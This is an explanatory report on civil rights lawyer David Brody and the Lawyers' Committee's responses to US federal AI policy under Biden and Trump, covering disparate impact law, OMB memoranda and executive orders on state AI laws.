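# David Brody and the Lawyers' Committee on US AI policy from Biden to Trump

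## Who is David Brody, and what can a president do about discriminatory AI?

David Brody is a US civil rights lawyer who works on discrimination by digital technology. He founded the Digital Justice Initiative, the programme on technology, privacy and racial justice at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and directed it until early 2025. The Lawyers' Committee is a racial justice legal organisation formed in 1963 at the request of President John F. Kennedy. Its main concern with artificial intelligence is algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system gives a protected group, such as a race or a sex, worse treatment or worse outcomes without justification. Brody and his colleagues wanted Congress to outlaw this. Meanwhile, they had to deal with presidents, who can issue directives faster than Congress can pass statutes, though directives are also easier to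 undo.

Brody came to the subject through privacy law. After Harvard Law School he started as a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. He clerked for two District of Columbia courts and worked at the Federal Communications Commission, where he helped write privacy rules for broadband customers, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's staff biography, *David Brody*. He launched the Digital Justice Initiative in 2019. (The broadcast journalist David Brody is a different person.)

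On 14 June 2022 he testified to a House subcommittee about a federal privacy bill. In *Statement of David Brody*, Brody (2022) argued that privacy rights are civil rights, because personal data lets companies use people's identities against them. He said federal law still allowed an online business to charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians. He said it also allowed a service to pick workers for recruitment with a discriminatory algorithm, so long as the service fell outside the legal definition of an employment agency.

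Brody left the directorship between January and May 2025. A speaker biography for a 2024 event, *David Brody*, still lists him as director. EPIC (2026) announced on 2 January 2026 that he had joined its board, and dated the start of his sabbatical to "earlier this year", which must mean 2025. His successor, Leah Frazier, came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, where she had brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that disproportionately harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The Lawyers' Committee's notice of her hiring, *Organization Expands Ongoing Work to Defend Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion*, is undated, but it describes Lina Khan as a former FTC chair, so it dates from after January 2025.

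Brody has since been affiliated with the Multiracial Democracy Project at George Washington University Law School, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, *David Brody*. He also sits on the board of CS&S, a technology nonprofit. According to CS&S's biography of him, he founded and runs another nonprofit, which the biography doesn't name.

### Who spoke for whom

Readers can easily mistake statements by Brody's colleagues for his own. Damon Hewitt, the organisation's president, often spoke for it while Brody was there, and Frazier and Shatorah Roberson, a senior policy counsel, took up AI policy after he left. The table draws on Brody's testimony, the Lawyers' Committee's press archive and its December 2025 newsletter, *Closing the Year with Impact and Resolve* (2025), and leaves out other statements.

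| Federal measure | Who spoke | Where |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, June 2022 | Brody | Testimony to a House subcommittee |
| White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, March 2024 | The Lawyers' Committee | Press release |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Brody | Testimony to a House subcommittee |
| AI Civil Rights Act, December 2025 | Hewitt | Press statement |
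| Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Roberson | Associated Press and PBS NewsHour |
| The same order | Frazier | Tech Policy Press |

### Disparate impact

A landlord who turns away applicants because they are Black is discriminating intentionally. Disparate impact is a separate legal ground for challenging a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. It requires no proof of motive, which makes it important for challenging discrimination by software, since software has no motives.

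A tenant-screening score might approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Black applicants would then be approved two-thirds as often as white applicants and rejected one and a half times as often. A court would want to know whether chance could explain the gap. With 20 applicants in each group, the score would approve twelve white applicants and eight Black applicants, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in four. With 1,000 in each group, the gap would be nearly nine standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

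The plaintiff must then tie the disparity to a particular practice, because the landlord might have rejected people for reasons unrelated to the score. If the plaintiff does so, the landlord can justify the practice, perhaps by showing that low scorers miss more rent. Even if the justification is good, the court also asks whether another method would serve the same purpose with less harm. Suppose the score counts eviction cases that the tenant won. If dropping those cases moved approval rates to 57% and 50% without increasing missed rent, the landlord would struggle to defend the original score.

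So the 60/40 split alone doesn't settle the argument. Such figures are also hard to get, because a rejected tenant sees only their own rejection, not the approval rates. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, notes that plaintiffs need both statistics showing disproportionate harm and proof that a less discriminatory practice exists, but AI companies may refuse to disclose their algorithms by claiming they are trade secrets. This lack of access is the best reason for the audits that Brody and the Lawyers' Committee kept asking for.

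Some outside research has found such gaps. In his 2024 testimony (*House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee*), Brody cited a review of more than two million mortgage applications in which approval algorithms were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Because the review compared similar applicants, it also partly addresses whether the gap was justified, which a raw approval gap does not.

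### What the White House can and cannot order

The rejected tenant could not directly use the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022. It sets out principles, but it does not bind landlords or agencies, nobody can sue to enforce it, and a new administration can undo it by ignoring it.

An executive order, such as Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, has more force. It is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and a valid one has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court ends it, according to *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The president enforces it mainly through authority over the officials who must carry it out. Private people usually cannot sue under it. It can affect companies indirectly, for instance through the terms of federal contracts,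 but only while the order lasts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule that federal contractors tell their workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president, is more specific. It tells agencies how to do things, such as buy and test AI. If a federal housing agency used the screening score, a memorandum could require it to check the score for bias first, but it wouldn't apply to a private landlord using the same score. OMB enforces the memorandum, and a later administration's OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress.

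A statute can give a tenant a claim against a landlord. It binds whoever Congress chooses to cover, including private companies, and it can let agencies, state attorneys general and individuals enforce it. Only another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional can undo it. Brody put the most weight on individuals' right to sue, which lawyers call a private right of action. In 2024 he told Congress that nearly every major civil rights law has one, and that communities of color historically could not rely on the government to vindicate their rights.

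A president therefore has power over how the government itself uses AI and how hard federal lawyers pursue discrimination under existing law. A president can use the second power to weaken enforcement as well as strengthen it. In December 2025, the Justice Department abandoned disparate impact analysis. Michael Pillera, who directs the Lawyers' Committee's Educational Opportunities Project, condemned the decision as lawless in the organisation's newsletter. A president cannot, however, give a rejected tenant a new right to sue alone.

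### Floors and ceilings

A president also cannot simply cancel a state law that gives the tenant such a right. Federal law can displace state law, a process called preemption, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) stresses that only valid federal law has this effect. Roberson similarly objected to Trump's December 2025 order, saying that a president has no authority to preempt state AI laws by executive order. That is correct as a general rule, but an agency regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, so a president can still press agencies to try to preempt state laws this way.

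Congress can preempt state law with a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. If Congress required an audit of tenant-screening software every two years, Illinois could demand one every year under a floor but not under a ceiling. Existing civil rights law leaves room for the states. Duke University (2022) points to clauses in the Fair Housing Act and the Civil Rights Act that preserve liability under state law.

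In 2024, Brody was open to a federal ceiling on state privacy laws if the federal law was at least as strong as the state laws it restricted. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a speech on the Senate floor, Merkley (2025) attacked the moratorium Congress considered that year as a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. The moratorium fell far short of Brody's condition because it would have restricted state laws without setting a federal rule.

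### The laws they wanted

The bill that brought Brody to Congress in 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, would have banned the use of personal data to discriminate, made companies test their algorithms for bias, and limited them to collecting the data their services reasonably needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), it had sponsors from both parties partly because it compromised on preemption and private lawsuits, the two issues that had blocked earlier attempts.

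Brody welcomed the civil rights section but disliked the compromise on lawsuits. Individuals would have had to wait four years to sue, and could then have recovered only proven losses, not punitive or nominal damages. A consumer whose first complaint left out a prescribed sentence could have lost the claim. Nobody could have sued to enforce the limits on data collection, which Brody considered the core protection. Orrick's *House Subcommittee Hears Testimony On Privacy Bill* (2022) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also found "major enforcement holes" in the bill. The bill never became law.

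The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law then wrote its own model bill for legislators to borrow from, the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), which adapted parts of the failed privacy bill to algorithms. It would ban algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, and require audits before and after release. Developers would need people's express consent to train on their data. Companies offering generative AI would lose any immunity for its output that they might have under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Hewitt presented the bill to the public, and the Lawyers' Committee's announcement linked it to Biden's executive order, many of whose principles the bill was meant to write into law.

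Brody used the model in 2024 to criticise another privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill's definition of a covered algorithm included any computational process, which Brody described as "any use of a computer". He wanted a narrower definition, limited to techniques such as machine learning and to decisions with serious consequences for people.

Members of Congress used much of the model in the AI Civil Rights Act, first in 2024 and again on 2 December 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers algorithms that make or assist decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, health care and policing. A company must first check whether harm is plausible. If it isn't, the company files that finding with the FTC. If it is, an independent auditor must examine the system before release, and the business using it must assess its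 effects every year.

The bill would also change the tenant's lawsuit. Once faced with a disparity, the company would have to show that its practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. The court would presume that the algorithm is a single practice, so the tenant would not have to identify which input caused the disparity. A winning plaintiff could receive triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive or nominal damages. Companies could not use a contract signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration. These terms supply most of what Brody had found missing in 2022, though Hewitt spoke for the organisation when the bill was reintroduced.

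The bill protects a broad set of traits, including income level and source of income, so a landlord or lender might have to justify many ordinary financial criteria. It applies to less government activity than its list of covered decisions suggests, because it defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm commercially. That definition seems to put the duties for predictive policing on the software's vendor and not on the police department. The bill does not preempt stricter state requirements, and Whitford (2025), in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*, described it as a base for states to build on.

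The bill has stalled in committee. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025) listed 30 House sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since its referral on the day it was introduced. The Senate version had five sponsors, also all Democrats, and the same history, according to LegiScan's *US SB3308* (2025). Both versions expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported. Any new version of the AI Civil Rights Act would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

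## What did they welcome in Biden's AI measures, and what did they find missing?

The Lawyers' Committee asked the Biden administration to act on AI before any of those bills existed. On 13 July 2021, it and 26 other groups wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on technology (ACLU, *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy*, 2021). Some of the groups also sent federal agencies three memos on discrimination in hiring, housing and financial services.

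The groups complained that Biden had no public agenda on AI and civil rights, and that guidance from Trump's first term, which favoured innovation over safeguards, was still in force. They wanted OSTP to help agencies find where AI was hurting people of color, to give civil rights groups seats on advisory bodies, and to fund research on preventing discrimination.

The memos were more specific. In January 2021 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, reported that it had not acted on any complaint about new hiring technology. Applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain, so the groups wanted the EEOC to open investigations without waiting for complaints. They wanted the housing department to test screening tools itself and to advise local governments to shield eviction records that landlords use unjustifiably.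 The third memo, the ACLU's *Addressing Technology's Role in Financial Services Discrimination* (2021), went to financial regulators and other agencies. The Lawyers' Committee signed all three memos, but most of the letter's signatories did not.

Brody's statement in the Lawyers' Committee press release was more general. He said bias in AI models was a barrier to economic opportunity and fair housing for "far too many Black Americans and other people of color". He said the federal government had a responsibility to address this, and hoped it would involve the people with a stake in the problem.

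### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022). Competition Policy International's *The US Publishes AI Bill of Rights* lists its five principles:

- safe and effective systems
- algorithmic discrimination protections
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
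- human alternatives, consideration and fallback

For the rejected tenant, these would mean a score that had been tested and did not discriminate or misuse personal data, an explanation of the rejection, and a person to appeal to. But according to its disclaimer, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was neither binding nor government policy, and OSTP did not intend its principles to limit any lawful activity by police or intelligence agencies.

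Brody still welcomed it, saying in the Lawyers' Committee press release that it established "a new generation of fair information practices". The first generation dates from 1973, when a US government advisory committee proposed rules for computerised records. Under the proposal, organisations could not keep secret databases about people, and people could see their records, correct them, and stop organisations from reusing them for new purposes without consent. Congress wrote versions of these rules into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies.

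Those rules help a tenant whose record is wrong, but they don't help much if the eviction record is accurate and the score treats it in a way that shuts out Black applicants. The Blueprint's principles on discrimination, testing and human review address that second problem, which is probably what Brody meant by a new generation, though he did not elaborate.

He also said that AI systems "cannot distinguish between acceptable patterns of data" and patterns that come from past inequity. Suppose landlords in one city have long filed for eviction more readily against Black tenants. A model trained to predict future evictions will rely on past filings. It can't separate filings that reflect a tenant's failure to pay from those that reflect a landlord's prejudice, because both look the same in the data and improve its predictions.

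This is right about the kind of scoring system Brody was describing, but its developers can still look for the problem. The *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), which the technology research group Upturn wrote with four others, cites research finding that there is almost always an equally accurate model that discriminates less. But someone has to search for that model, and the Blueprint could not make companies do so.

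That explains why Brody said Congress had to act. In June 2022 he had criticised the American Data Privacy and Protection Act for its limits on private lawsuits, but in October he said Congress "must pass" it. He evidently thought a flawed law was better than principles that companies didn't have to follow.

### Executive Order 14110

In June 2023 a coalition of other groups asked the White House to give the Blueprint force in a second way, by making it binding on federal agencies through OMB. The request appears in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*. The Lawyers' Committee had also called for executive action to adopt the Blueprint's principles.

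Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 7 contains most of its civil rights provisions. The order gave the housing department 180 days to issue guidance on how tenant screening can break the law, including through its use of eviction and criminal records. The same guidance had to cover online housing advertisements, another request from the 2021 memos. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring. The health and agriculture departments had to address the software that states use to run benefit programs, including how people could appeal to a human.

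The order was weaker on lending, where it only "encouraged" two independent regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. The housing and hiring guidance would explain existing law, so it would give a tenant a clearer argument under that law without creating a new legal claim.

Section 10.1 went further for the government's own use of AI. It gave OMB 150 days to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. OMB was to take many of these practices from the Blueprint, including checks for disparate impact, notice to the public and human review of adverse decisions.

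The Lawyers' Committee called the order a meaningful step, and Hewitt said it could begin a path to a future "where AI empowers instead of oppresses". The order told agencies to study AI in the criminal justice system, but the organisation said the order did not do enough about harmful uses by law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. Hewitt wanted civil rights protections to apply to law enforcement's use of AI too. Brody does not seem to have commented publicly on the order.

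The order's text supports the objection. Section 7.1 gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance, predictive policing and forensics, and to recommend safeguards and limits. The section did not ban any police use of AI or set minimum standards in the meantime. Section 7.2 directed agencies to prevent AI discrimination in government programs and benefits, but it exempted their civil and criminal enforcement powers.

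Part of this gap was outside Biden's control, because state and local police make most arrests in the United States and a president cannot give them orders. But he could have restricted the FBI and the immigration agencies directly, so the objection is strongest for federal law enforcement. Seeley George (2023), of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, raised the same doubt on the day Biden signed the order.

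The Lawyers' Committee apparently also helped prepare a joint comment, published by EPIC (2024), for the attorney general's report. In the comment, civil rights and privacy groups told the Justice Department's research agency that police use of AI was causing significant civil rights harms to Black people and other people of color.

### The letter to the Justice Department

The order also required the Justice Department to bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices, which it did by January 2024. On 1 February the Lawyers' Committee and nine other groups wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland and to Kristen Clarke, who ran the department's Civil Rights Division and had preceded Hewitt at the Lawyers' Committee. They thanked the department for acting quickly and asked it to do more.

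Upturn's *Letter to DOJ re* (2024) proposed a joint policy statement on how agencies would decide whether an algorithm discriminated unlawfully. It also called for a working group to build the government's capacity to test for discrimination, and for monthly meetings with outside organizations. Its most demanding request was for agencies to look for ways to make companies test their systems regularly and search for less discriminatory ones. The groups believed existing law already allowed this.

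They also wanted agencies to require companies to collect demographic information for these tests. Without it, a landlord could not calculate the 60% and 40% approval rates in the earlier example. This conflicts somewhat with Brody's argument that companies should collect less personal data, since a company must record or estimate people's race to run the test. The groups limited the request to anti-discrimination purposes, but the data collection would still need firm rules against using the information for anything else.

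### OMB's rules for federal agencies

On 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), known as memorandum M-24-10. Its strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. An appendix listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including tenant screening, hiring, credit scoring, benefits eligibility, immigration risk assessments, crime forecasting and facial recognition in policing. The memorandum therefore addressed part of the Lawyers' Committee's objection to the order.

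A federal housing agency that wanted to use the tenant-screening score first had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data. It then had to test the score under realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by an office that had not helped develop it. The agency also had to consult affected communities and check whether other data, such as a ZIP code, could stand in for race. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the score for decisions.

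Once the score was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it for discrimination and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year. It generally had to tell people when the score had led to a decision against them and, where feasible, let a person reconsider the decision.

The memorandum's test for bias was ambiguous. Agencies had to look for significant disparities in a model's "performance", and the memorandum gave accuracy, precision and reliability as examples. A model could be right about 80% of applicants in each group and still approve 60% of white applicants but only 40% of Black applicants. An agency that checked only accuracy would miss that gap in approval rates, which is where a disparate impact lawsuit starts. It might have caught the gap under its separate duty to reduce disparities that perpetuate harmful bias, but only if it had looked at approval rates.

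Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, though OMB could grant a single extension of up to a year. Seven weeks after the deadline, Trump returned to office and revoked the order behind the memorandum. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

### A right to opt out?

The Lawyers' Committee applauded memorandum M-24-10, and Hewitt, not Brody, again spoke for it. Hewitt called the memorandum "a major milestone" in keeping taxpayers' money away from discriminatory technology, and said it was telling that the government had begun by regulating itself while AI was "almost entirely unregulated". The organisation said the memorandum advanced core parts of its model bill, and Hewitt called on Congress to do its part.

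The press release also said that the memorandum gave the public "the right to opt-out when agencies use AI technology". This overstated what Young had ordered. Agencies had to offer a human alternative only for rights-impacting AI, and only where this was practicable and lawful. They were exempt if they used the AI solely to detect fraud, respond to cybersecurity incidents or conduct a criminal investigation. So if fraud software flagged a person's benefits claim, that person could not insist on a human from the start. An agency could also waive the option if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. No one could enforce the opt-out as a right, because a footnote stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public.

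The press release did not mention waivers, although they could apply to much more than the opt-out. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would create what the memorandum called "an unacceptable impediment" to essential agency work. The officer could also decide that a system on the list did not actually affect rights, perhaps because staff gave its output little weight. Both decisions required a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, a public summary.

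The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency and removing barriers to its use. So an officer whose own project was running late would decide whether a safeguard was an unacceptable impediment.

The Brennan Center for Justice's *Federal Government Announces New Rules on Artificial Intelligence; Brennan Center Reacts* (2024) focused on this problem. Faiza Patel, who directs the center's liberty and national security program, welcomed the safeguards but said agencies had "too much leeway to opt out". She wanted exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, with rigorous review by OMB. The center warned that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI could use the waivers to avoid basic safeguards altogether.

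The ACLU was more worried about what M-24-10 left out. The memo did not apply to national security systems, and it exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It also allowed agencies to withhold sensitive law enforcement information, and did not protect people from AI used by state agencies, even those that received federal money. The ACLU did credit OMB with covering a suitably broad list of uses and making waivers more transparent.

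Civil rights groups had asked OMB to limit waivers before it issued its final memorandum. In December 2023, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023) asked OMB to make waivers expire and to let people appeal them to another senior official. Nine groups then asked for a strong presumption against waivers, and for some practices that no agency could waive, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024). The Lawyers' Committee signed neither document. The final memorandum required officers to recertify waivers every year and publish summaries, but it provided no appeal and left every practice open to waiver.

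An agency that waived bias testing for a housing score, for example, would generally have had to explain why in public, which would have made many abuses visible. This requirement was a weaker check on police and immigration agencies, which had more grounds for secrecy. The Lawyers' Committee had warned about those agencies in October but did not repeat the warning in its March statement.

### The argument over "equity"

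Conservatives objected to the civil rights provisions themselves. The Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* quoted Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying the order would require AI companies to advance equity and embed critical race theory in "every aspect of AI". Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, imagined the government using AI, rather than people, to decide by race who receives benefits, who faces a tax audit and who is prosecuted.

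Civil rights groups saw the order as an application of existing law. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said in a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner that the order used existing civil rights authority against discriminatory AI. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in the group's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) that people can cause harm with AI whether or not they mean well, which is the usual argument for disparate impact rules.

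The order's text does not support Hamilton's prediction. Section 7 repeatedly targets unlawful discrimination, which would include prosecuting people because of their race, and M-24-10 required human oversight of significant decisions. Rufo also exaggerated what the order required of companies, since its civil rights section mostly directed agencies to write guidance.

But the conservatives were right that "equity" went further than existing law. M-24-10 directed agencies to reduce disparities that decreased equity, as well as those that led to unlawful discrimination. An agency might therefore have had to change a lawful system, which gave people who accept unequal results under neutral rules a real reason to object.

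How the agency made the change would also matter. If it stopped counting eviction cases that tenants had won, it would treat every applicant alike and probably make the score more accurate. If it set a lower passing score for Black applicants, it would treat people differently by race, which Hamilton feared and civil rights law generally forbids. Neither the order nor the memorandum directed agencies to set different passing scores by race, but under M-24-10 agencies had to work out for themselves how to reduce a disparity lawfully.

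## What did they object to in Trump's AI orders?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking an order does not cancel what agencies have already done under it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. So three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review those actions and change any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, with its checks for bias, stayed in force until April. Later that year Trump targeted disparate impact claims and then state AI laws. The objections from Hewitt, Roberson and Frazier were to his order on state laws.

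### New rules for federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and issued M-25-22, which covers buying AI. Trump had ordered the rewrite of M-24-10 in January, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

Officials said the old rules were too slow. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The complaint had some basis, as the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, had also found that agencies and vendors could struggle to fit AI guidance around existing purchasing rules. But overlapping procedures don't explain why OMB dropped the checks for bias in particular.

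The new memorandum keeps much of M-24-10. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include decisions about access to housing, so a federal housing agency's tenant-screening score would still qualify.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, under realistic conditions | Kept |
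| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and data quality | Kept, with costs added |
| Independent review | Required | Kept |
| Disparities between groups | Agencies had to look for them and reduce them | No separate duty |
| Monitoring | Included checks for discrimination | Kept for performance and adverse effects generally |
| Consultation | Affected communities | End users and the public, where appropriate |
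| Notice of an adverse AI-assisted decision | Generally required | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Where feasible | Kept, where appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Limited option | Dropped |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides | Kept, with a further exemption for small pilots |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The agency must still record how the score might affect civil rights, so its staff might well notice that they were approving 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. But M-25-21 contains no instruction to look for that gap or narrow it. The rejected tenant can still appeal to a person in many cases but, without notice that software was the main basis for the decision, may not know there is anything to appeal.

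The change also addressed the conservative complaint that "equity" went beyond existing law. OMB could have addressed it more narrowly by deleting the passages on equity and keeping the tests for unlawful discrimination. Federal agencies must still obey anti-discrimination law, but they no longer have the instruction that would have helped them detect their own violations.

The new deadline mattered too. It fell 16 months after the old one, so agencies got more time to adopt fewer safeguards.

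M-25-22 tells agencies to prefer American AI products, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and secure contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate what they buy. Those terms support the kind of scrutiny Brody had asked for, because an agency can't properly test a vendor's score if the contract keeps it from examining how the score performs.

### The order against disparate impact claims

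On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and told the attorney general to begin repealing or amending the Justice Department's own.

Trump argued that disparate impact law treats unequal results as a sign of discrimination even when nobody intended it and everyone faced the same rules. He said this pushes employers and other businesses to consider race to even out their results, and he declared that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. The worry has some basis, since a nervous landlord might find it easier to adjust approvals by race than to defend a score in court. But a landlord can win a disparate impact case by justifying the score, and adjusting approvals by race would invite a lawsuit for intentional discrimination.

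The order could not abolish the tenant's disparate-impact claim. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims, so an applicant can still sue a private landlord.

The order did more damage where only the government can enforce disparate impact rules. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Agency regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private parties cannot sue under those regulations. If a federally funded police department used biased software, for example, local residents depended on federal officials to bring a disparate impact case. The Justice Department dropped its own Title VI disparate impact rules in December 2025, the decision that Pillera called lawless.

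Trump also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempted state disparate impact laws. Eight months later, Frazier (2025) argued in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* that the order on state AI laws looked more like a way to expand the president's "assault on disparate impact liability" than a measure about AI regulation. Trump's earlier instruction supports that argument.

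### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed that order on 11 December 2025. It is Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A statement by civil rights groups on the Lawyers' Committee's website misnumbers it as 14179, which is the number of the January order.

Trump gave three reasons for acting. He said fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that states increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. His only example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

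The order works through several departments:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- States on that list would lose access to some leftover money from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies would also consider withholding other discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law while it received the money.
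- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its own ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. He told them to exempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. The exemptions apply only to the proposed bill, so the task force can still challenge state laws on any of these subjects.

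### An invitation to discriminate?

Hewitt called the order "a virtual invitation to discrimination" because it would punish states for protecting their residents. The groups in the statement, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, objected that Trump was blocking state rules without putting a federal standard in their place.

Taken literally, Hewitt's phrase overstates what the order does. The order doesn't permit landlords to discriminate, and state and federal civil rights laws remain in force. Trump also wrote that the eventual national framework should safeguard communities, but he didn't explain how or list discrimination among the harms it should prevent.

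Hewitt's argument about incentives was stronger. In April, Trump had told federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact liability wherever they could, which left the states as the main public enforcers. In December, he threatened the funding of states that tried to do that job with AI laws he considered onerous. A state that needed the money might agree to stop enforcing a valid law, and tenants would then lose its protection without a court having ruled on it.

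The strength of the threat depends on the law authorizing each grant. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs authority from Congress to add such a condition. The order reflects this limit by directing agencies to determine whether they "may" impose such conditions. The broadband penalty also depends on Commerce's list, which was due by 11 March 2026, and it is unclear whether Commerce published it.

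Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Can a president preempt state law?

Roberson objected that a president has no authority to preempt state AI laws by executive order. The civil rights groups made the same argument in their joint statement. They added that Trump had implicitly admitted this by asking for legislation, and that he was directing agencies to "manufacture a conflict" between state and federal law.

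They were right about presidential power, but the order does not declare any state law void. It sends lawyers to court to ask judges to do that. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* likewise concludes that creating the task force changes nobody's legal duties, and that a state law falls only if a court blocks it. (The same analysis treats a referral from Commerce as a necessary step. The order does not, since it lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce never listed.)

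So Roberson's objection refutes a claim slightly different from the one Trump made. It applies better to the instruction that the FTC explain the circumstances in which state laws "are preempted," because that wording presupposes that some are. It does not rebut a lawsuit arguing that a state law violates the Constitution, because that argument does not depend on a federal AI law.

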